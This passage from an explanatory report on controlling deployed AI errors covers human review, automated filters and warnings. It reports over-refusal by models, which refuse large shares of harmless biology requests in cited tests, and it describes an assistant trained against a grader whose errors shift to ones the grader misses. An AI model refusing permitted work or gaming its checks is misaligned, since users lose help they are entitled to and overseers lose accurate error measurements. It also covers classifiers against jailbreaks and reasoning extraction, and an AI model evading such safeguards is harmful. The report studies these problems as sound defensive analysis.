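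Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tests, because people with work to finish notice when the model doesn't help. They add that this holds only if the reward captures what users want. In programming it often can, because bad code eventually fails and users delete it. The reward is much less likely to do so when a user asks whether to leave a job or confront a relative, because the consequences may take months to appear and the user may never connect them with the advice.

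The support company can meet this condition for wrong policy answers. It can compare each answer with the written policy, or check later whether it honoured the refund the assistant promised. Neither result depends on whether the customer was pleased. Training on these results should reduce the harm. Thumbs-down ratings can still help staff find faults to investigate, even if the company never uses them as a reward.

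A feedback loop can also hide harm when the company uses the same grader to train the assistant and to measure its errors. Suppose the grader catches 4,500 of the assistant's 5,000 wrong answers a day, and the company trains the assistant to avoid answers the grader flags. If 4,000 of those errors turn into errors the grader misses, the measured number of wrong answers falls from 4,500 to 500. This looks like a large improvement, but the assistant still gives 5,000 wrong answers a day and customers still lose 20,000 dollars a day.

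To guard against this, the company can have people grade a random sample of conversations and never use those labels for training. Grading 19,100 conversations by hand once a month adds about $640 a day, or 3% of what wrong answers cost. The graders should have the written policy and the customer's refund records, because a polite refusal of a valid claim can look correct from the conversation alone.

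## Checks by people: review, checklists and sign-off

A feedback loop corrects a fault only after customers have encountered it. The support company could also add a *procedural check*, in which an employee verifies an answer before it takes effect. Such a check can stop an error the first time it occurs, so it seems suited to failures that are too harmful to allow even once. But the company pays for every output it checks, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

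### Forms of check

| Form | What the checker sees | What the checker decides | What the checker can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every output | Each draft reply and the question | Send, correct or reject it | Errors that look plausible |
| Sampled inspection | A random selection from a batch | Release or hold the whole batch | Rare errors, and any outside the sample |
| Checklist | The reply and a fixed list of questions | Whether each step is complete | Anything not on the list |
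| Second reader | The reply, often with the first reader's verdict | Agree or object | Errors that deceive both readers |
| Sign-off | Often only a summary and other people's assurances | Whether to take responsibility | Whatever earlier checks missed |

Reviewers can miss errors even when they read every output, because a reply that confidently misstates an obscure refund rule looks the same as a correct one until the reviewer opens the policy. A checklist can require them to compare the stated refund period with the current rules, but it doesn't prevent an employee from ticking the box without looking.

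Sampled inspection, unlike the sampling that measures prevalence, ends in a decision about a batch. Suppose the assistant drafts 10,000 letters about a price change, and an employee reads 50 at random and holds the batch if any of them is wrong. If 5% of the letters are wrong, the employee has a 92% chance of stopping the batch. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance falls to 22%. A single disastrous letter has only a 1 in 200 chance of being among the 50.

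Sign-off makes a particular person accountable, which may lead that person to insist on a proper check. But a manager who signs without rereading anything learns nothing new about the output.

### When a check pays

A check is worth its cost if

probability of harm × severity × share caught > cost of the check

Suppose an employee at the support company takes 30 seconds to check a reply, which costs 25 cents, and catches 80% of wrong policy answers. If 1 in 200 conversations contains such an error and each error costs $4, a check prevents 1.6 cents of losses on average. Checking all million conversations each day would take over 1,000 full-time reviewers and cost $250,000, while preventing $16,000 in losses.

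Suppose 1,000 conversations a day are disputes about expensive orders, in which the assistant is wrong 10% of the time and each error costs $50. These disputes make up a thousandth of the traffic but cause a quarter of the loss. Checking one costs the same 25 cents and prevents $4 of loss on average, so the company would spend $250 a day to save $4,000.

The company should therefore focus its checks on the riskiest conversations. At this price and catch rate, a check saves more than it costs when the expected loss exceeds about 31 cents per conversation, and the average expected loss from wrong policy answers is only 2 cents. Staff can often identify the risky conversations from simple facts such as the topic, the sum of money or an objection from the customer.

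The cost of review includes the reviewers' own mistakes. If reviewers wrongly changed 1% of correct answers, and each of those changes also cost $4, reviewing all conversations would cause $39,800 of new losses a day. That is more than twice the loss that review prevents, so the company would lose money on it even if the reviewers were unpaid.

A second reader is worth paying for only if they catch errors the first reader missed. In the disputes over expensive orders, the first reader leaves 2 errors in every 100 conversations. A second reader who catches 80% of them prevents a further 80 cents of loss per conversation. If both readers tend to miss the same errors and the second catches only 20% of them, the benefit falls to 20 cents, which is less than the check costs.

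### Two studies of the surgical checklist

Surgery offers some of the best evidence on whether a fixed checking procedure reduces harm. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Staff confirm the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so part of the improvement could have come from other changes in the hospitals, or from staff knowing that researchers were watching them.

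*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) found a much smaller change. The study used health records from 101 hospitals to compare about 109,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with about 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both differences. The data are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues observed.

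Ontario's hospitals had lower death rates to begin with, so by the break-even rule the checklist could prevent less harm there. Ontario required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported very high rates, but the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in a commentary on the study that staff had probably not really used it. A Norwegian trial supports the view that the checklist can work. Surgical departments at two hospitals adopted it in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

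An AI operator could easily repeat Ontario's experience. If the support company measures its reviewers by completed checklists, they will complete the checklists, but just as many wrong answers may still reach customers. The company can measure this separately by grading a random sample of replies that have already passed review.

### Over-reliance on the machine

People who review an AI system's output start from its answer, which can pull their judgement towards it. They may trust the output more than it deserves (*automation bias*) or stay close to the first answer they see (*anchoring*).

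*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial was small and used written cases, but it suggests that training in AI doesn't reliably protect a reviewer from being misled by a model's errors.

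The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. Requiring some participants to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A company that makes its reviewers write a full replacement for every answer they reject should expect them to reject fewer answers. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect, but those who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

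The damage can be serious when reviewers trust a bad system for years. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes software that an international testing company used to detect cheating in English tests for British visas. The software compared voices to find people who had sat the test for others. Over three years it flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before the company declared a result invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. A reviewer who hears one recording at a time may find each flag believable, but anyone who had looked at the total would have seen that the software was useless. Companies therefore need to monitor the overall figures as well as review individual cases.

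Sometimes reviewers recognise an error and still don't act. Hoffmann describes doctors who follow an automated score for the risk of opioid misuse because they fear losing their licence if they appear to prescribe too much. American investigators found many crashes in which a partly automated car handed control to the driver less than a second before impact, which left the driver formally responsible but with no time to act.

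Remedies for over-reliance are uncertain. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have made the problem worse in some experiments, and people who know more about AI may reject its good advice. The support company could ask reviewers to look up the relevant policy before they see the assistant's answer. This keeps the answer from anchoring their judgment, but it makes the check slower and more expensive, which is another reason to reserve it for risky cases.

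### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers also become less reliable when they seldom find anything, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 1 in 10 did, and 30% when 1 in 100 did. People who rarely find a target give up sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

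Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where fewer than 1% of images show cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

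These experiments used images, and the results may not apply to reading a chatbot's replies. If they did, the support company's assumed catch rate of 80% would be too high for a review of all conversations and slightly too low for a review of risky ones. If reviewers caught 70% of errors at the low error rate and 84% at the high one, a check would prevent 1.4 cents of loss in an average conversation and $4.20 in a dispute over an expensive order. Directing checks by risk sends reviewers to costlier errors and also keeps those errors common enough to hold their attention.

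As an assistant makes fewer errors, its reviewers will miss a larger share of them, but fewer errors will reach customers overall. If 10% of answers contain an error and reviewers miss 16% of those errors, 1.6 errors reach customers in every 100 answers. If the error rate falls to 1% and the miss rate rises to 30%, only 0.3 errors do.

The prevalence effect matters much more for the severe failure. Suppose that failure can happen only when the assistant changes many customer records at once, which it does 1,000 times a day. Each of these changes then has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $20 million loss, which is an expected loss of $20. Under the break-even rule, a 25-cent check is well worth the cost, even if the reviewer would catch only 30% of failures.

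But a reviewer who catches 30% of dangerous changes is a poor defence, because the chance of a severe failure within 1,000 days would drop only from 63% to 50%. Even 30% may be optimistic, since reviewers would see about a million harmless changes for every dangerous one, a far lower prevalence than in any of these experiments. The company should still pay for the check, because it is cheap, but it can't treat approval as proof that a change is safe. Unlike review, a spending limit or a delay that makes the change reversible doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

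Airports reduce the prevalence effect by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The support company could likewise plant 20 dangerous-looking requests a day among the 1,000 record changes, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect. Reviewers would then find something regularly, and after ten days the company could estimate their catch rate to within about six percentage points. The extra reviews would cost $5 a day. But staff can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of, so a high catch rate is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new kind.

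### Invented citations in court filings

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with names, dates and quotations. Checking by people ought to work better here than almost anywhere else, because a lawyer can look up each case and must sign the filing, the opponent has a strong incentive to find faults in it, and a judge reads it afterwards.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was unconfirmed. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). More than half of these date from 2026.

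Most of the people involved had no lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American cases in the database on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Britain, of which 64% involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers. Neither source gives an error rate for either group, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

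#### How the checks failed

In a New York trademark case, a lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. Repeated AI review adds little if the reviewing tool has the same weakness as the tool that made the error, just as a second human reader adds little if both readers miss the same errors.

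A corrected draft needs to be checked again, because any correction can introduce new errors. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found false quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

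Sign-off failed in another New York case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes a lawyer's sworn statement that she had manually checked her citations against legal databases. The court concluded that she could not have done this, because looking up any of the invented cases would have exposed it at once. She had to pay $2,500.

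Judges make the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal judge in Mississippi whose order cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to write a draft, which the court said should never have entered the record. An appeals court removed the judge from the case.

#### Rules and penalties

Courts have responded with rules and with punishment. Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judges Step Up Sanctions on Attorneys Misusing AI* reports that around 40 American judges outside the bankruptcy courts had issued orders on AI by late 2025. Some orders require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, and a few judges have banned it. Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires both disclosure and a certificate that somebody has independently reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy, according to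 Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders. In 2026 Florida's supreme court adopted a statewide rule for filings. It requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Some courts have decided against such rules. One federal appeals court considered a certification rule and declined to adopt it, and Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that a magistrate judge in Illinois withdrew his own order as unnecessary and slightly burdensome. Lawyers already had a duty to check what they sign, and Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets courts punish them for misstating the law.

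The penalties vary widely. Vaquill found monetary penalties, counting both fines and orders to pay an opponent's legal fees, in 158 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was about $110,000. In the trademark case, the court entered judgment against the lawyer's client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly.

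The break-even rule helps explain why a modest fine may not change behaviour. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs two minutes to check each of the 60 citations in a brief. Checking them all costs $600, which a $3,000 penalty justifies only if the lawyer expects at least a 20% chance of having to pay it. The lawyer may also fear for their reputation or licence, but most of the harm from an invented case falls on the client, the opponent and the court. Checking can therefore seem a waste of the lawyer's time even when it is clearly worthwhile for everyone involved, taken together.

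Rodriguez (2026) makes a similar argument in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, based on federal decisions under Rule 11 in which individual fines ranged from $250 to $7,500. He concludes that these sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, partly because skipping the check saves them money. He proposes giving judges more freedom to impose suitable penalties and to compensate the people harmed.

#### Whether the rules reduced the problem

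The number of cases rose even as courts issued more orders and fines. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The rules may still have slowed the rise, since lawyers were also using AI far more often.

The quarterly number of cases has recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by 23 November. The last figure is too low for a fair comparison because the quarter had more than five weeks left and Charlotin often finds cases late. Charlotin's overall total grew by 150 after the October count, so at least 33 of the added cases were decided before the fourth quarter. Late additions could also shrink the 19% fall between the first and third quarters.

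Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. An unreviewed analysis that *Nature* reported in November 2026 supports him. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, researchers tested 20 newer models with prompts that had exposed flaws in earlier ones and found that the latest almost never cite nonexistent academic sources. Lawyers may also have become more careful after reading about colleagues' punishments. The case counts can't separate these explanations, so they are not evidence that the courts' rules reduced the problem.

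A better test would compare courts that adopted a verification rule with similar courts that didn't, before and after the rule took effect. Researchers would have to run the same citation checker on all filings, or on a random sample, and report the share that cite invented cases. Florida's rule could be tested this way because it applies statewide from a known date.

Invented citations in scientific papers give some reason to doubt that existing checks by people are enough. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, in which invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates 146,932 invented citations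 in 2025 alone, in a collection of about the same size that also includes preprints. The biomedical audit found only 4,046 in three years, so the totals depend heavily on what each audit covers and counts as invented, but both found a steep rise that editors and reviewers had not stopped.

An article in the National Law Review argues that courts should require every electronic filing to link its citations to authoritative legal sources, instead of relying on the lawyer's promise. Lawyers would have to find each case to link to it, and judges could open it with a click. This should expose most cases that don't exist, but it would help less with other errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Somebody would still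 have to read the decision to discover that a real case doesn't support the lawyer's argument.

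## Automated filters, refusals and warnings

An automated filter is a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. It can check all of a million conversations a day, whereas paying people to do so would cost far more than the errors do. It can also block a wrong answer before the customer sees it. However, it blocks harmless requests by mistake, and an operator who wants to prevent very severe harms has to accept many more of these mistakes.

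### From a score to an action

Developers train a filter on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The filter scores the customer's request, the assistant's reply or both, with higher scores indicating that harm is more likely. The operator sets the score thresholds for each action. The support company might send low-scoring replies unchanged and add a warning to those with slightly higher scores. It might rewrite riskier replies, for example by replacing a stated refund period with the text of the policy, and block those with the highest scores.

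Many filters also label the type of harm, so operators can handle each type differently. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a freely available filter, gives the example of automatically blocking a request that the filter classifies as cyber abuse with high confidence. Operators might send a less certain case of regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a person.

Anthropic also varies its response with the type of request. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, when the filters on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 flag certain cybersecurity requests, a less capable model answers instead and the user sees a notice. The filters simply block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. They also check files and search results, so a user can trigger them with text that somebody else wrote.

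### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a conversation has probability p of causing a harm of severity s. If the company allows it, the expected loss is p × s. If the company blocks it, it loses c whenever the conversation was harmless, which is an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. Blocking is cheaper when

p × s > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (s + c)

For the support company, c is 20 cents, the assumed cost of making a customer rephrase a question or wait for an employee. A wrong policy answer costs 4 dollars, so the company should block a reply if the probability that it is wrong exceeds 0.20 / 4.20, or about 5%. For a severe failure costing 20 million dollars, the threshold is about one in 100 million.

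At the 5% threshold, the company should be willing to block up to 20 harmless replies to stop one wrong one. Used as a filter, the grader from the section on monitoring would block only about 2.2 harmless replies for each wrong one. Each day it would stop 4,500 wrong answers and about 9,950 harmless ones, saving $18,000 at a cost of about $2,000. For the severe failure, the company should be willing to block up to 100 million harmless conversations to stop one harmful one.

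The cost of blocking also varies between customers. If a needless refusal costs a customer 2 dollars because they need help urgently, the threshold for blocking a policy answer that may be wrong rises to 33%. A single threshold will be too strict for some customers and too lax for others.

The rule requires a probability, but a filter's score often only ranks replies. Staff can convert a score to a probability by checking 1,000 replies with similar scores and counting how many are wrong. If about 50 are, that score corresponds to 5%. They can't do this for a threshold of one in 100 million, because by the rule of three they would need 300 million conversations with similar scores and no severe failures to show that the probability was below it.

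Developers can instead start from the rate of refusals they are willing to accept. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) generally did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, setting thresholds so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They then tested the filters against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This method limits needless refusals, but developers must still measure how much harm gets through.

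### When needless refusals become a harm

A very low threshold for blocking can make financial sense and still annoy many people. Suppose the support company knows only that severe failures arise in conversations about account changes, which make up 5% of its traffic. Each of these conversations then has a one-in-50-million chance of causing a severe failure. That is twice the threshold, so under the rule the company should block all 50,000 of them every day. This would cost 10,000 dollars a day and prevent an expected daily loss of 20,000 dollars. But the company would refuse ten harmless requests for every wrong answer the assistant now gives.

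The company would avoid most of these refusals if it knew more about the danger. If severe failures can happen only when the assistant changes many customer records at once, the company needs to block only 1,000 requests a day, at a cost of 200 dollars.

Anthropic made a similar choice when it released Fable 5 in 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

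Over the following weeks, Anthropic's staff rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to the weaker model. Users could now get help with laboratory results or symptoms, but the filter still stopped professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, meaning the filter still blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

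A needless refusal can also cost the user money. For its newer models, Anthropic charges for some requests that its filters stop before the model has written anything. These include requests stopped by the biology filter, so a user pays even when that filter stops a harmless request by mistake. The charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on Anthropic's safeguards, and the company says it charges only in the categories with the lowest false positive rates.

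### How often models refuse harmless requests

Refusals can come from a filter or from the model itself, since developers also train models to decline harmful requests. *Over-refusal* means that either one refuses a harmless request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports how often several models refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The requests covered 16 areas of the company's usage policy in seven languages.

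| Model | Refusals through the programming interface | Refusals on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

All four models refused more often on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface. They were also safer on the website. Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 1.46% of harmful requests there, compared with 3.66% through the interface. Other differences between the settings may explain part of both changes, since Opus 5 always reasons before answering on the website but not always through the interface.

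These figures leave out the filters that Anthropic adds in production, so they don't show how often users are refused. Fable 5 has the lowest rate in the table, yet it launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic said early on that the filters switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that Tech Jack Solutions repeats but nobody outside Anthropic has verified. The share could have been close to 100% for someone who asked only about biology.

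Over-refusal rates are also hard to compare over time because Anthropic changes its test questions between releases. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a 2025 model, gives rates of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The lower rate for Opus 5 therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic's models have improved since then.

Specialist tests have found far more over-refusal. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research questions, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. The test put only 12 harmless questions to each model, five times each, so the results depend heavily on which questions were chosen. Changing the surrounding instructions raised Sonnet's rate to as much as 61.7%. The RefusalBench online leaderboard lists Sonnet 4.6 at 32%.

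A model can avoid over-refusal by refusing nothing, so the over-refusal rate means little unless the test also includes requests that a model should decline. The leaderboard has a category for *dual-use* requests, which could serve beneficial or harmful purposes, and counts refusing them as a success. GLM-5 refused none of the harmless requests but only 9% of the dual-use ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused all of the dual-use requests but also about a third of the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 came closer to separating the two groups, refusing 3% of the harmless requests and 82% of the dual-use ones. Many dual-use requests come from legitimate scientists, however, so some of the refusals that the leaderboard counts as successes block legitimate work.

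*BioFirewall* (2026) compared how models responded to genetic or protein sequences from toxins and from harmless sources. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxin sequences but only 6.6% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold for refusing would have raised both rates, so Opus 4.8 must have been better at telling the two kinds apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused nothing in either group.

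Information about the user can also help with this. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This fits the threshold rule, because a suspicious history raises the probability that an ambiguous request is harmful. OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely. But honest users whom the company flags by mistake will get worse service from then on.

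### What filters cost to run

The best published figures on the extra computing and refusals caused by filters come from Anthropic's defences against weapons-related requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The improved version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest version needs about 1% more computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05%.

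Most of the saving in computation came from using a filter that needs a lot of it only where a simpler filter finds something suspicious. The simpler filter can have a low threshold because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the latest version, this filter is a *probe*, a small calculation on the numbers that the model already produces while writing its reply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for one openly available model, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

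They ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second filter, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so more than 99 in 100 suspicious exchanges were cleared on closer inspection. Their comparison of four designs shows what each step saved:

| Design | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Share of real queries refused |
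|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate filters for requests and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads each reply together with the request | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, expensive filter for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, probe and expensive filter for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Refusals fell by about a third from the previous generation, from 0.073% of queries in this table to 0.05%. Anthropic describes the fall as an 87% drop because it starts from 0.38%. The last step in the table slightly increased refusals but used much less compute. The reduction in compute is larger and better supported than the reduction in refusals.

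Suppose the support company spends one cent on computing per conversation, or 10,000 dollars a day. A filter with the 2025 figures would cost 2,370 dollars a day in computing and 760 dollars in needless refusals, so it would pay for itself if it prevented at least 16% of severe failures. A filter with the latest figures would cost about 200 dollars a day and would have to prevent only 1%. Nobody knows whether a filter against the company's own severe failure would perform like one against weapons requests, but at about 200 dollars a day, it could be worth running despite that uncertainty.

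Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few people can be refused often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. If one query in 1,000 were about a sensitive branch of science, and a system refused 0.05% of traffic, all of it from those queries, it would refuse half of them. Operators therefore need to measure refusal rates by subject as well as overall. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the earlier filters, describes preliminary experiments in which researchers reduced false positives by finding harmless subjects that a filter refused too often and adding them to its training data.

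Other developers publish less about costs. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for harmful behaviour by the model comes at "significant compute cost", but its summary gives no figure. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how developers screen traffic, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to decide what its slower Safety Reasoner should assess, and sometimes runs the assessment separately to avoid delaying the reply. A late assessment is adequate only for harms that the company can still correct after the reply.

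### Do warnings change what users do?

Blocking is too drastic for many minor harms, so operators also use milder measures that leave the decision to the user. They can link to sources, state how uncertain an answer is, show a general disclaimer, ask for confirmation before an action or remind users to check important facts. These measures take little effort to add, but most of them reduce harm only if users act on them.

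Suppose a warning takes one cent's worth of a customer's attention and prevents a tenth of the losses from wrong answers. The support company should then show the warning when the probability of an error is between 2.5% and 5%, and block the reply when the probability is higher. If the warning prevented less than about 5% of the losses, it would not be the best choice at any level of risk.

The available evidence suggests that general disclaimers may not make people less likely to follow an AI system's advice. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous written cases. After each diagnosis, the students read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the alternative diagnosis, and could then change their answer. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed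 their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The students were also sceptical from the start, giving the advice about half the weight that people give to advice in similar experiments, so a warning had little trust to reduce. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial can't show whether a warning helps people reject advice that is clearly wrong.

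Patients may react differently from medical students. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn says that removing medical disclaimers will make people worry less about false advice. He may be right, but that wouldn't show that the disclaimers made people check what they read.

A warning about a particular reply gives users more to act on than a general warning. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each chatbot reply and highlight passages that may be invented, overconfident or flattering. The extension silently recorded problems in the conversations of 45 frequent chatbot users for one week, then displayed warnings in the second.

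Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. Some did report changes, including one who began to put less emotion into their messages after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them. The study had no separate control group, so even the greater awareness may partly come from taking part in research about AI risks.

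The extension flagged 44% of replies in the second week, mostly for minor problems. Warnings this frequent give users little guidance about which replies to check. The checking model was also often wrong. In a test on 100 conversations, it agreed with the researchers about whether there was any problem 75% of the time, slightly more often than an independent person did (71%). The support company could make its warnings rarer and more informative by showing them only where an error is both likely and serious.

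*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not stop specific false claims from influencing their reasoning.

Ignoring a general warning can also be sensible, for the same reason that the company shouldn't have staff review every reply. A 30-second check costs a customer about 25 cents of their time. It saves at most 2 cents on an average answer, but up to 5 dollars in a dispute about an expensive order. A useful warning has to single out the answers worth checking, which a permanent line at the bottom of the screen can't do.

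### Repetition, source links and confirmation prompts

Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that users may stop noticing a disclaimer they see repeatedly, and that some may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Elangovan and colleagues cite computer security research in which people gave repeated or badly explained warnings less attention over time. Their own study can't show whether this happens with chatbots, because participants saw the warnings for only a week and could earn up to 40 dollars extra for rating them. An operator could test this by showing a warning to a random half of new users for several months and measuring how often each group checks answers or acts on wrong ones.

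Source links and statements of uncertainty are more promising for minor harms because they can make checking quicker or show where it is needed. A link to the exact paragraph of the refund policy might reduce a customer's check from 30 seconds to five, and its cost from 25 cents to about 4. Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier systems that displayed sources or the model's uncertainty, and conclude that such features can influence how people use AI answers. However, a link to the wrong policy, or a confident label on a wrong answer, could make the error more convincing.

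Confirmation prompts are harder to ignore because they interrupt the user. The closest evidence concerns *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that require people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* cites research showing that these can reduce over-reliance. Elangovan and colleagues note that more intrusive measures may work better but also disrupt what people are doing.

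Suppose the support assistant can cancel orders, and 1% of its cancellations are mistakes that cost 10 dollars each. A prompt that shows the order and asks the customer to confirm takes five seconds, or about 4.2 cents of their time. The prompt is worth showing if customers catch at least 42% of the mistakes. If the assistant asks for confirmation before every trivial step, customers may learn to click without reading, and the catch rate could fall below that. The company should reserve prompts for actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

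Even a well-designed confirmation prompt offers little protection against the severe failure, in which one customer's action also changes thousands of other people's records. The customer usually can't tell that the action will do this, and the other people never see the prompt.

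## Methods for rare catastrophic failures and what they cost

The support company expects one severe failure in 1,000 days, and the filters, reviewers and confirmation prompts described so far would each miss some severe failures. The company sees too few of these failures to learn from them, but it can study the steps that lead to one and add barriers along the way. This is Rasmussen's analytical strategy applied to AI. The company pays for this work in advance and may never find out whether it prevented a failure.

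### Tracing how a failure could unfold

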